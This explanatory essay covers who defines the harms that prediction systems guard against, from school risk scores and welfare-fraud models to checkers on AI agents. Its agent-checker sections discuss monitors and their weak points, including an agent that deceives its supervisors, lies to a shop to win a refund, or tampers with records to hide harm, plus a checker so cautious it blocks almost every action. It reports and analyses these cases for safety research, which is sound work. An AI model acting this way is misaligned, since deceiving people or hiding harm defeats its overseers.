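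Limiting a system to outcomes that everyone agrees are bad isn't neutral. If one group suffers from something that others don't recognise as a harm, such as racial bullying that teachers dismiss as teasing, requiring unanimity gives the others a veto. People who agree on the outcome can also disagree about the threshold for acting. For example, everyone may want to prevent a pupil's suicide, but some may object to calling 300 families to prevent one.

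### What people want may not be on the list

So far the council has chosen the options and other people have ranked, weighed or labelled them. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that options chosen this way can leave out what people want most. Their example is San Francisco, where from 2011 families ranked schools and an algorithm matched children to places. The school district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access, but schools remained segregated, and in 2018 the district voted to redesign the system.

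Families could apply to any of 72 elementary schools, but researching them took a long time, and parents without a car couldn't use many of them because there were too few school buses. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, so that children didn't have to leave to find a decent school, but parents couldn't express that by ranking the existing schools.

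Robertson and Salehi identify three assumptions behind such systems: that people have fixed preferences among the available options, that those preferences reflect all their relevant needs and values, and that some way of combining them shows what is best for the group. Parents in San Francisco formed their preferences partly by asking people like themselves, and better-off White parents tended to want the same few schools. Giving every child their first choice would therefore have left the schools segregated.

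The same could happen in the town. A parent who ranks self-harm above arrest and leaving school early may actually want the school to stop excluding pupils, or want a bus that runs after six. The council would record her vote for a self-harm model and think it had consulted her. Robertson and Salehi still think collecting preferences can help when people have fairly equal power and resources. They suggest letting people say which features of a school matter to them, comment on the system's rules, and discuss its aims with one another.

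Discussion can help in ways that a survey can't. People can correct factual mistakes, discover that they meant different things by a word, and propose new options. Discussion can also reveal practical problems while they are still easy to fix. Cheng and colleagues mention a tool proposed in Boston to set school start times in a way that would cut bus costs and improve racial equity. Its designers hadn't allowed for the burden on parents with children at several schools, especially those with inflexible jobs, and the city didn't adopt it. Feffer and colleagues recommend debate alongside voting, because a better formula can't reconcile conflicting values by itself.

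Technical tools can make such discussions more useful. In 2014, a researcher showed San Francisco officials simulations of a proposal to give local pupils priority over pupils from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations suggested that the proposal would hinder fair access, and the officials rejected it. The town's analyst could show residents how the list of 100 pupils would change under each definition, without identifying any of them.

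Deliberation takes time, though, and the people most likely to be flagged often have the least time to spare. A meeting at six on a weekday will mostly attract people who have a car and a babysitter. Paying for childcare and transport would help, but confident speakers can still dominate the discussion, and a parent may not want to criticise the agency in front of an official who could open a case on her family. Discussion can also push a group towards a more extreme version of what most members already thought.

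Some people will still disagree after hearing every argument. The council should announce how it will settle such disagreements before opinions are known, because afterwards everyone can work out which voting rule favours their side.

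## Harm predictors that check the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as sending email or moving files. It may take thousands of actions a day, too many for people to discuss each one, so some developers have a second system check each action before it happens. Whoever builds the checker has to define harm in advance, for actions that nobody has thought of yet.

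*OSGuard* (2026) describes a working checker for agents that operate a computer. A language model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, and labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If the checker blocks an action, it gives the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes a different action.

*SEAM* (2026), a test for AI agents, counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge that it harms the person it is for. No instruction or page in the test is harmful by itself, so an agent can spot the danger only by combining facts from different pages. For example, one page might show that a guest is allergic to nuts, and another that a cake contains almonds. The definition of harm is easy to apply, but it excludes harm to anyone the action isn't for, so an agent that got its user a refund by lying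 to a small shop would pass.

### A checker without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious checker called a Scientist AI. They worry that a very capable agent could deceive its supervisors, and that a checker with its own goals might do the same. A Scientist AI would therefore only explain and predict. One part would generate theories to explain observed data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would consider many theories at once, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. It would also treat "somebody wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements, so that it could learn from human writing without imitating the writers.

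The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would lead to harm, and the system would block the action if that probability crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues leave the threshold to "our risk tolerances". They suggest adapting existing language models as checkers in the short term and training the full system from scratch later. The proposal is a research plan, so it contains no evidence of how well such a checker would work.

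### When one reading is enough to block an action

Developers will probably state a safety goal in ordinary language, such as "do not harm the pupil". Bengio and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a version without loopholes, because it seems impossible to spell out the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. They want the checker to consider many readings of the goal instead:

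1. It generates the plausible interpretations of the goal.
2. It estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them.
3. It rejects the action if that probability is above the threshold.

Suppose a school's agent finds that a 15-year-old has written about self-harm in a private journal on her school laptop, and proposes emailing her parents. The checker uses five equally plausible readings of "do not harm the pupil". Four are about her physical safety, and the email has a 1% chance of violating each. Under the fifth, a breach of confidence is harm, and the email has a 90% chance of violating it. The average is about 19%, so a checker that averaged these probabilities, with a 25% threshold, would allow the email. The Scientist AI would block it, because the chance of violating at least one reading is at least 90%.

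Under this rule, the predictor can block an action because of a single plausible reading of the goal. This is the opposite of restricting a system to outcomes that every group calls bad. The rule makes sense when an action is irreversible and the developer doesn't trust the wording of the goal. But the estimated risk grows with the number of readings. An action with an independent 5% chance of violating each of ten readings has about a 40% chance of violating at least one.

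The rule causes problems when readings conflict. On a sixth reading, not telling the parents might itself harm the girl. A checker that examined both options would then reject both. If it examined only the actions the agent proposed, it would block the email and the school would stay silent, although nobody had judged that silence was safer. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the checker could identify the safest option, pass the task to a simpler AI with narrower limits, or defer to a human. Deferring works well if the school has a counsellor on duty. Somebody must also decide which readings are plausible. If the checker treated as plausible a reading on which killing a mouse is a harm, it could stop an agent from booking pest control.

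An earlier experiment, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), shows that extreme caution can have drawbacks, though it concerned uncertainty about facts and not about the meaning of harm. The paper considers several theories that all fit the data. One is right, but nobody knows which. To be sure of not underestimating a risk, one has to use the theory that gives the highest estimate.

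Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in a simple game in which an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns. A reward above a set limit caused an "explosion" and ended the game. When the checker took even improbable theories into account, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but also earned little. When it used only the most probable theories, explosions were frequent. They list limiting overcaution as an unsolved problem. They also calculate that an agent with a 10% risk of exploding on every turn would have a 93% chance of exploding within 25 turns, so a risk threshold that seems low for one action can be far too high for a long task.

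### Log-odds and the comparison with abstaining

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposal a mathematical form. "Disinterested" means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The designers specify a harmful event, H, which either happens or doesn't. Before releasing an output, the system predicts the chance of H if it releases the output and the chance of H if it abstains. The paper mainly analyses the release of the predictor's own answers, but developers could use the same comparison to check an agent's proposed action.

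The system compares the two chances by their *log-odds*, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. If p₁ is the chance of H after releasing the output and p₀ is the chance after abstaining, then

rise in log-odds = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

A fall counts as zero. The system withholds the output if the rise is at least α, a level that the designers set.

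For a chance of 0.1%, the odds are 0.001/0.999 and the log-odds are −6.907. For 0.2%, the log-odds are −6.213, which is 0.694 higher. The table compares this increase with two other cases.

| Chance of H if the system abstains | Chance of H if it releases the output | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 0.694 |
| 20% | 33% | 13 | 0.678 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 0.703 |

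The three rises in log-odds are nearly equal because each output roughly doubles the odds of H, and doubling the odds always adds about 0.69. But if the system released such an output in 1,000 situations, it would cause about one extra harmful event in the first case and 130 in the second. If α were 0.69, the system would withhold the first output and release the second, which would seem perverse to designers who mainly wanted to reduce the number of harmful events.

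Log-odds are still useful for catastrophes, whose probabilities may be tiny. A rule that allowed any rise of less than one percentage point would let an output increase the chance of a deadly pandemic from 0.1% to 1%. In log-odds that is a rise of 2.3, which a moderate α would catch. Designers who choose between the two scales are making a value judgement about whether relative or absolute increases in risk matter more.

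The rule also has no term for benefits, unlike a threshold set by weighing the good and bad effects of acting. If a medical answer and a joke raise the chance of H by the same amount, the system treats them alike. Designers could set a higher α for useful work, but the rule provides no way to calculate how much higher.

The designers chose abstention as the baseline with which each output is compared, and this measure shares a weakness with the counterfactual account of harm. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions that they could get elsewhere within minutes, releasing the instructions adds little to the chance of an explosion, so the system may release them. Alice could use the same argument to defend stealing Bob's golf clubs, since Eve was about to steal them.

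### What the theorem guarantees

The predictor also does the checking, so one that consistently underestimated harm would approve its own harmful outputs. The paper calls a predictor *dangerous* if using it with the check in place would raise the log-odds of H by more than a second limit, A_safe, over the whole period of use. The main theorem states that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

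R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by the size of their errors on the training objective. C is the most by which training can multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines assuming C exists, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how small R and C are. Nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to bring about a harm that is hard to achieve. They argue that C is small because nothing in training favours the predictors that cause harm.

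The paper illustrates R with a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 healthy users only if the checker wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The real share could be far larger, because a single false belief about what drives people to despair could produce thousands of the errors.

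The theorem defines danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it doesn't protect against hazards the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover uncoordinated honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Even the ideal reasoner might exceed A_safe, because many small increases in the log-odds of H can accumulate. For example, if 100 outputs each raised the log-odds by 0.05 and the increases simply added up, the chance of H would go from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that this won't happen.

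The theorem takes H as given, so designers can't use it to decide what H should be. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a normative decision that people should make. The predictor couldn't make it for them. It would record "torture is wrong" as something that a particular person said, and Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that it would arrive at the moral truth.

Their argument suits some choices of H better than others, because it requires an event that would hardly ever happen by chance. Their examples include an AI system escaping human oversight, and one actor gaining more than a specified share of economic or political resources. But an agent can delete a family's photos with a single mistake, so the argument about coordinated errors gives no reason to expect such deletions to be rare.

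### An imperfect definition and a risky default

Bengio and colleagues admit that identifying the right H is very difficult. They add that an H able to withstand "optimization pressure" would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. But they say that H "does not need to be perfect" for their purposes, because it affects only the check and their analysis. A flawed H would not give the predictor a bad goal, since the predictor is not supposed to have goals. (This slightly understates the role of H, because the paper also requires training to give enough weight to questions about H. A designer who changed H later might have to retrain the predictor.)

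That defence is sound for the predictor, but it doesn't help anyone harmed by an action that H leaves out. A capable agent that keeps looking for ways to finish its task may find harmful actions that H doesn't cover, much as a school that maximises attendance can neglect safety. The agent might also tamper with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that "harm happened" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. A checker that had learned the second meaning would not flag an agent that hid the harm it caused. They suggest that a cautious checker could allow for both meanings and block the first attempt at tampering, provided that it counted tampering as harmful.

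The comparison with abstention assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice. When abstaining is risky, Bengio and colleagues say that designers need a separate analysis to set the threshold, and that an agent needs a safe default action. Suppose a self-driving car is heading towards a child. It has a 50% chance of hitting her if it does nothing, 45% if it swerves and 2% if it brakes. Swerving and braking are both less risky than doing nothing, so both pass the check. If the designers had made braking the default, swerving would raise the log-odds of hitting her by about 3.7 and would probably fail. To choose that default, they would have had to work out beforehand what the car should do in an emergency.

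### Deaths, dollars and what they leave out

Lawmakers and AI companies have tried to define the worst outcomes with numbers. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of the most powerful models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these include helping to create chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and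 evading its developer's control. An earlier draft of the bill set the human threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an Assembly analysis of that draft.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that negotiators replaced much of its text with language similar to that of California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the act also has a category of "critical safety incident", which can be much smaller than a catastrophe. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) qualifies if it results in injury to one person.

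Companies have set higher thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples and counted only devastation that would not have occurred without the model. California's definition instead requires that the model materially contributed, so it could cover a disaster that would have happened anyway.

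Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the document never defined "severe harm", so readers couldn't tell whether an incident that killed ten people would disprove the claim. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), by contrast, the top score on a 100-point scale of harm covers permanent data loss and exposed credentials such as passwords.

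Numerical thresholds are clear, but they contain value judgements that are easy to overlook. California's definition treats a serious injury the same as a death. It leaves out an incident that kills 49 people and destroys $900 million of property, because both figures fall below its thresholds. It also requires a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to one suicide a day for a year, in separate conversations, might never meet it. Measuring damage in dollars gives more weight to expensive property, so the definition would cover the destruction of 11 mansions worth $100 million each but not of 10,000 homes worth $50,000 each.

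The list also leaves out some kinds of harm. California and New York both exclude lawful activity by the federal government, however many people it harms. Counting deaths and dollars would not capture the harm done by an agent that unfairly refused thousands of people a flat, or by one that failed to pass on a warning that somebody needed. *AgentDoG* (2026), a system for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by agents, includes unfair allocation, harm from inaction and the disruption of public services among its categories. A longer list covers more of what people care about, but it gives a checker more reasons to block an action, and people are more likely to disagree about the items on it.

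The state laws determine which risks developers must plan for and report, and a high threshold keeps that work manageable. The same threshold would be a poor definition of H for a checker on an agent that handles a family's email, because hardly any single email changes the chance that 50 people will die. The agent's operator could instead check each action against several events, such as permanent loss of data, injury to one person and a catastrophe, and set a separate limit on the probability of each.

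## Who may settle the definition, and when not to predict

Suppose the town's analyst, without telling anybody, changes the youth programme's aim from preventing arrests to preventing injuries. The new definition may well be better, but nobody gave the analyst the job of deciding what the town should prevent. If the elected council votes, after a public debate, to predict which pupils will "become a burden", it has the right to make that decision but has chosen a bad definition.

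The reasons for a definition determine whether it is good, but it is legitimate only if somebody with the right to adopt it did so. More evidence about injuries could show that the analyst was right to care about them, but it wouldn't give the analyst the council's authority.

### The case against predicting individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) challenge a whole class of systems. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals, then making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. A college would be doing this if it used machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admitted those with the best predictions. Training a model to copy the college's admissions officers would not count, because that model doesn't predict a future event. The term also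 excludes hand-written rules, and policing tools that predict where crime will happen rather than who will commit it.

Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, including newspaper stories, machine-learning papers and descriptions of data science contests, and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight that were still in use, widespread, important in people's lives and documented well enough to examine. Three are COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. The other five, listed on their project page, predict job performance (HireVue), dropping out of college (Navigate), loan repayment (Upstart), suicide (Facebook) and the risk of insuring someone's life (Velogica).

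Developers of these systems commonly claim that they are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra tutoring won't keep her |
| The target may not match the construct | Arrests stand in for crimes |
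| The training data may not match the people scored | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance between groups | Groups that reoffend at different rates can't have equal error rates of every kind |
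| A proper way to challenge decisions uses up the time that automation saves | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, often using incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to object |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every system, 56 combinations in all. They rate the evidence as concrete for 22 combinations and partial or circumstantial for 34, including all seven for Velogica. They blame the incomplete evidence partly on companies' secrecy. Secrecy is a good reason to demand more openness, but a lack of information about Velogica doesn't show that its predictions are poor. Their better argument is that the objections arise from steps every such system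 requires, such as choosing a target and acting on the result. But a problem that can arise in every system may be minor in some.

Wang and colleagues also apply their objections to joint replacement, which Kleinberg and colleagues had offered as a problem that needs only prediction. Giving the operations of the riskiest 10% of patients to others would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can properly decide whether that is too many without hearing from the patients.

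### A narrower thesis and the burden of proof

In the February 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues concluded that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that people should treat it as illegitimate until its developers show otherwise. In the published abstract (2024), they instead say that their concerns cause it "to fail on its own terms". The draft's introduction already contained much the same phrase, so the published version changes the emphasis without retreating from the evidence.

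The later wording fits the argument better. The draft argued only that a system must at least be as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers claim, because the public accepted it on that basis. It didn't adopt a particular theory of legitimacy. A court may have had the right to buy a tool that turned out to be disappointing, and the analyst who secretly changed the town's target would have lacked authority even if every prediction had come true.

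Both versions put the burden of proof on developers. Until now, campaigners and researchers have had to show that each system does harm, usually without access to the data. Under the draft, developers need more justification when a government runs the system, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the system imposes burdens rather than offering opportunities. For example, a travel agency needs very little justification to predict who wants a holiday.

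In their review of the Allegheny tool, Dare and Gambrill thought critics had to show that it was worse than unaided screeners. It is hard to see how families could do that, since the county holds the records. But Dare and Gambrill were right to compare the tool with existing practice. If a new tool has to be nearly faultless while existing practice needs no defence, an agency may keep a worse method because nobody has measured it. A fairer rule would require the agency to show that the tool is better than what it replaces.

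### What prediction replaces

The main defence of prediction starts from that comparison. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, point out that American social programmes mostly use *categorical prioritization* instead of leaving caseworkers free to choose whom to help. Officials decide which attributes deserve priority, divide people into categories (such as income above or below a line) and write rules for ranking the categories. Johnson and Zhang studied waiting lists for housing vouchers and formulas for school funding.

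Such rules can accommodate several values at once, but they also reflect power and stigma. According to the McCourt School's *How do policymakers decide whom to help?*, points systems for housing vouchers often rank homelessness below age and disability, perhaps because older and disabled people have stronger lobbies. Officials can award those points without stating what outcome they are trying to prevent, and a caseworker's private judgement is even harder to inspect. A model's developers, by contrast, have to choose a target, which other people can then criticize, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they showed that cost was a poor measure of need.

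Wang and colleagues accept that formal models can make discrimination easier to see, but reply that officials could test their own rules too, and that simple formulas worked out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. Residents can also argue about "pensioners first" more easily than about a model with thousands of inputs. The defence therefore works best for systems whose owners publish the target, the inputs and the threshold, and doesn't help a tool like COMPAS, whose maker kept its method secret.

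Discretion can also be better than an algorithm. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up either by managers or by an algorithm. The rate of timely completion was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. The algorithm assigned work and didn't decide whom to investigate, so the result may not apply to risk scores, but it is a reason not to assume that managers' judgement adds only bias.

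### Who could settle it

An agency can settle the definition itself. Its staff know which services exist, and they can correct a bad target quickly. Local bodies in the United States have discretion over how to allocate housing vouchers, as Zhang and Johnson (2023) describe in *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State*. But an agency may prefer an outcome that makes its own work look successful, or let a supplier choose the outcome. Wang and colleagues warn that governments often don't notice they are delegating policy when they buy a system.

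A legislature has a stronger claim to decide which harms justify coercion, because it debates in public and voters can remove its members. But it is slow and can't foresee every borderline case. The people a system flags may have little influence over the legislature, especially if they are children or prisoners who can't vote.

A public consultation can reveal objections that officials and legislators have missed, but it doesn't give the participants any authority unless somebody has agreed to be bound by the result. If the council asks parents what to predict and then ignores their answers, the parents have had no say in the decision.

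Courts can protect people the majority doesn't care about. But they usually have to wait for somebody to bring a case, and they are better placed to reject an unlawful definition than to write a good one. They may also be unable to examine how a score was constructed, as in the Loomis case, where the judges still allowed courts to consider the scores.

The people affected could also appeal, but for this to work they need an explanation, access to their data and a reviewer who can change the decision. Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems seemed to provide all three adequately. Even a good appeal normally corrects only the facts of one case. A mother in Allegheny County might prove that a jail record belonged to someone else, but she would have no obvious way to argue that the county should predict something other than removals. A council could fix this by having its reviewers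 report repeated complaints about the target, and by promising to reconsider the target when they do.

These methods can work together. It seems reasonable to let an agency define who is offered a mentor, provided it publishes the definition. When the intervention is detention or the removal of a child, a legislature should set the limits and the people affected should be able to go to court.

### The European ban on some crime predictions

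European Union legislators decided in the AI Act that authorities may not make certain predictions. Under Article 5(1)(d), nobody may sell or use an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime based *solely* on profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate somebody) or on the person's traits and characteristics. The lawmakers' examples of characteristics include nationality, debts, number of children and type of car. They reasoned that the presumption of innocence requires judging people on their actual behaviour.

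This reason doesn't depend on the predictions being wrong. If a model could forecast crimes perfectly from people's debts and cars, most of Wang and colleagues' objections would no longer hold, but the ban would still apply.

The ban is narrow, however. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban doesn't cover predictions about places, administrative offences or systems used only for national security. The ban also allows tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. To make the word "solely" harder to evade, the European Commission's guidelines require any additional information to be real, substantial and meaningful. A police force probably couldn't make a score based on debts lawful by adding one trivial fact, but a tool that relied mainly on past convictions would probably be allowed.

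Legislators left some terms unsettled. Countries differ on which acts are crimes, and the EU's Court of Justice can review a country's classification case by case. The Act also exempts Ireland and Denmark from parts of the ban because of their special positions under the EU treaties.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. A year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the same article to deal with AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Crime prediction tools that the ban doesn't cover are generally high-risk,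 so police may be able to use some of them before the Act's safeguards apply. Data protection law still applies in the meantime.

Governments can also stop a faulty tool without a ban. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to fix or abandon OxRec, which predicts reoffending. The service used it about 44,000 times a year, and an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases.

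### Amsterdam's abandoned model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, for checking welfare applications, but abandoned it after a pilot from April to July 2023. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes how the model used 15 pieces of data, including housing, income and earlier benefits, to label each application as worth investigating or not. One employee checked the label, another investigated if necessary, and a third made the final decision.

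The city wanted to keep people from receiving money they weren't entitled to and falling into debt, and to keep officials from investigating honest applicants for no reason. The model learned which data were associated with past applications that had required further investigation. Its definition of a suspicious application therefore came partly from the earlier practice that the city hoped to improve.

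Amsterdam was unusually open about its welfare fraud algorithm. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) contrasts the city with Rotterdam, which admitted that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Amsterdam ran such tests and revised its model when they revealed bias. But according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. This result fits the view defended in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

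Critics can fairly say that if a careful city with plenty of time and money couldn't make such a model work, others should hesitate. Defenders can answer that the city discovered the bias because it had a model to test. When it dropped the model, employees went back to deciding whom to investigate, and they may have biases of their own. In the city's earlier analysis, the model had appeared to treat groups more equally than existing practice did on almost every sensitive characteristic. One pilot can't settle this dispute, but Amsterdam did accept the burden of proof by saying beforehand that it would keep the new method only if the pilot showed it was better for residents.

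The register now lists Smart Check as "out of use". Its entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the city's claims that the model is fairer and more effective than current practice, but omits what went wrong in the pilot. A resident who wanted to argue against a similar system would have to learn about those problems elsewhere.

### When to do without individual predictions

Sometimes an agency can prevent a bad outcome without predicting who is most likely to suffer or cause it. Courts use risk scores partly to predict who will miss a hearing. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reminding defendants of their court dates makes them less likely to miss one. A reminder costs little and doesn't harm defendants who would have come anyway, so courts have little reason to score people first. In the Peruvian experiment, too, suggesting completion dates for cases raised timely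 completion by about 4 percentage points.

General measures become less attractive when help is expensive. Suppose the town can spend its budget on either 100 mentors, who prevent 40% of departures among the pupils they help, or a free evening bus for everyone. As before, 120 of the 1,000 pupils would leave without help, including 45 of the 100 with the highest scores. A simple rule based on absences picks out 300 pupils, 77 of whom would leave.

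| Use of the money | Would-be leavers reached | Departures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors for the 100 highest scores | 45 | 18 |
| Mentors by lottery among the 300 | about 26 | about 10 |
| Mentors by lottery among all 1,000 | 12 | about 5 |
| A bus that prevents 10% of departures | 120 | 12 |

The bus would have to prevent 15% of departures to match the predictive model. If it prevented only 10%, six more pupils would leave than under the model. The council might still choose the bus, because it needs no private records, labels no child as a future failure, and is useful to the 880 pupils who would have stayed. If the bus prevented only 2% of departures, the case for it would be much weaker.

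A lottery among people who meet a minimum standard is easy to explain and gives everyone who qualifies the same chance, but some of the people in greatest danger will lose the draw. Wang and colleagues suggest it for university places and research grants, where nobody can predict success well. They think it may be unsuitable for setting bail, where defendants can demand stricter equality of treatment.

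Another option is to sort people into categories, which Wang and colleagues defend using the early American rollout of COVID-19 vaccines. Officials gave priority to groups such as older people, health workers and people with weak immune systems, although a model could have ranked everyone by their risk of dying. The categories were partly predictive, since age strongly affects that risk, but they also allowed officials to reward health workers for putting themselves in danger. People could understand the order, argue about it and plan for their turn. But categories are crude, so an age limit can put a healthy 65-year-old ahead of a sick 64-year-old, and well-organised groups can lobby for a better place in the queue.

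An agency could also try to make help less scarce. Moon and Guha (2026) observe in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that researchers have mostly tried to improve these tools' accuracy, fairness and validity, and have paid less attention to how prioritising people affects the results. If the council funded 300 mentoring places instead of 100, fewer pupils would depend on small differences in their scores. But the council would have to find the money, and pupils might gain more if it were spent on a better school or a warmer home.

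Some decisions about individuals remain even after an agency has done all this. A county that gave poor families money might receive fewer calls to its child-protection hotline, but its screeners would still have to decide what to do about each call. They can't choose which families to investigate by lottery, and investigating every family would be a large intrusion. Wang and colleagues allow that a predictive system may be legitimate when no alternative, including shutting it down, avoids its faults without causing other serious harm.
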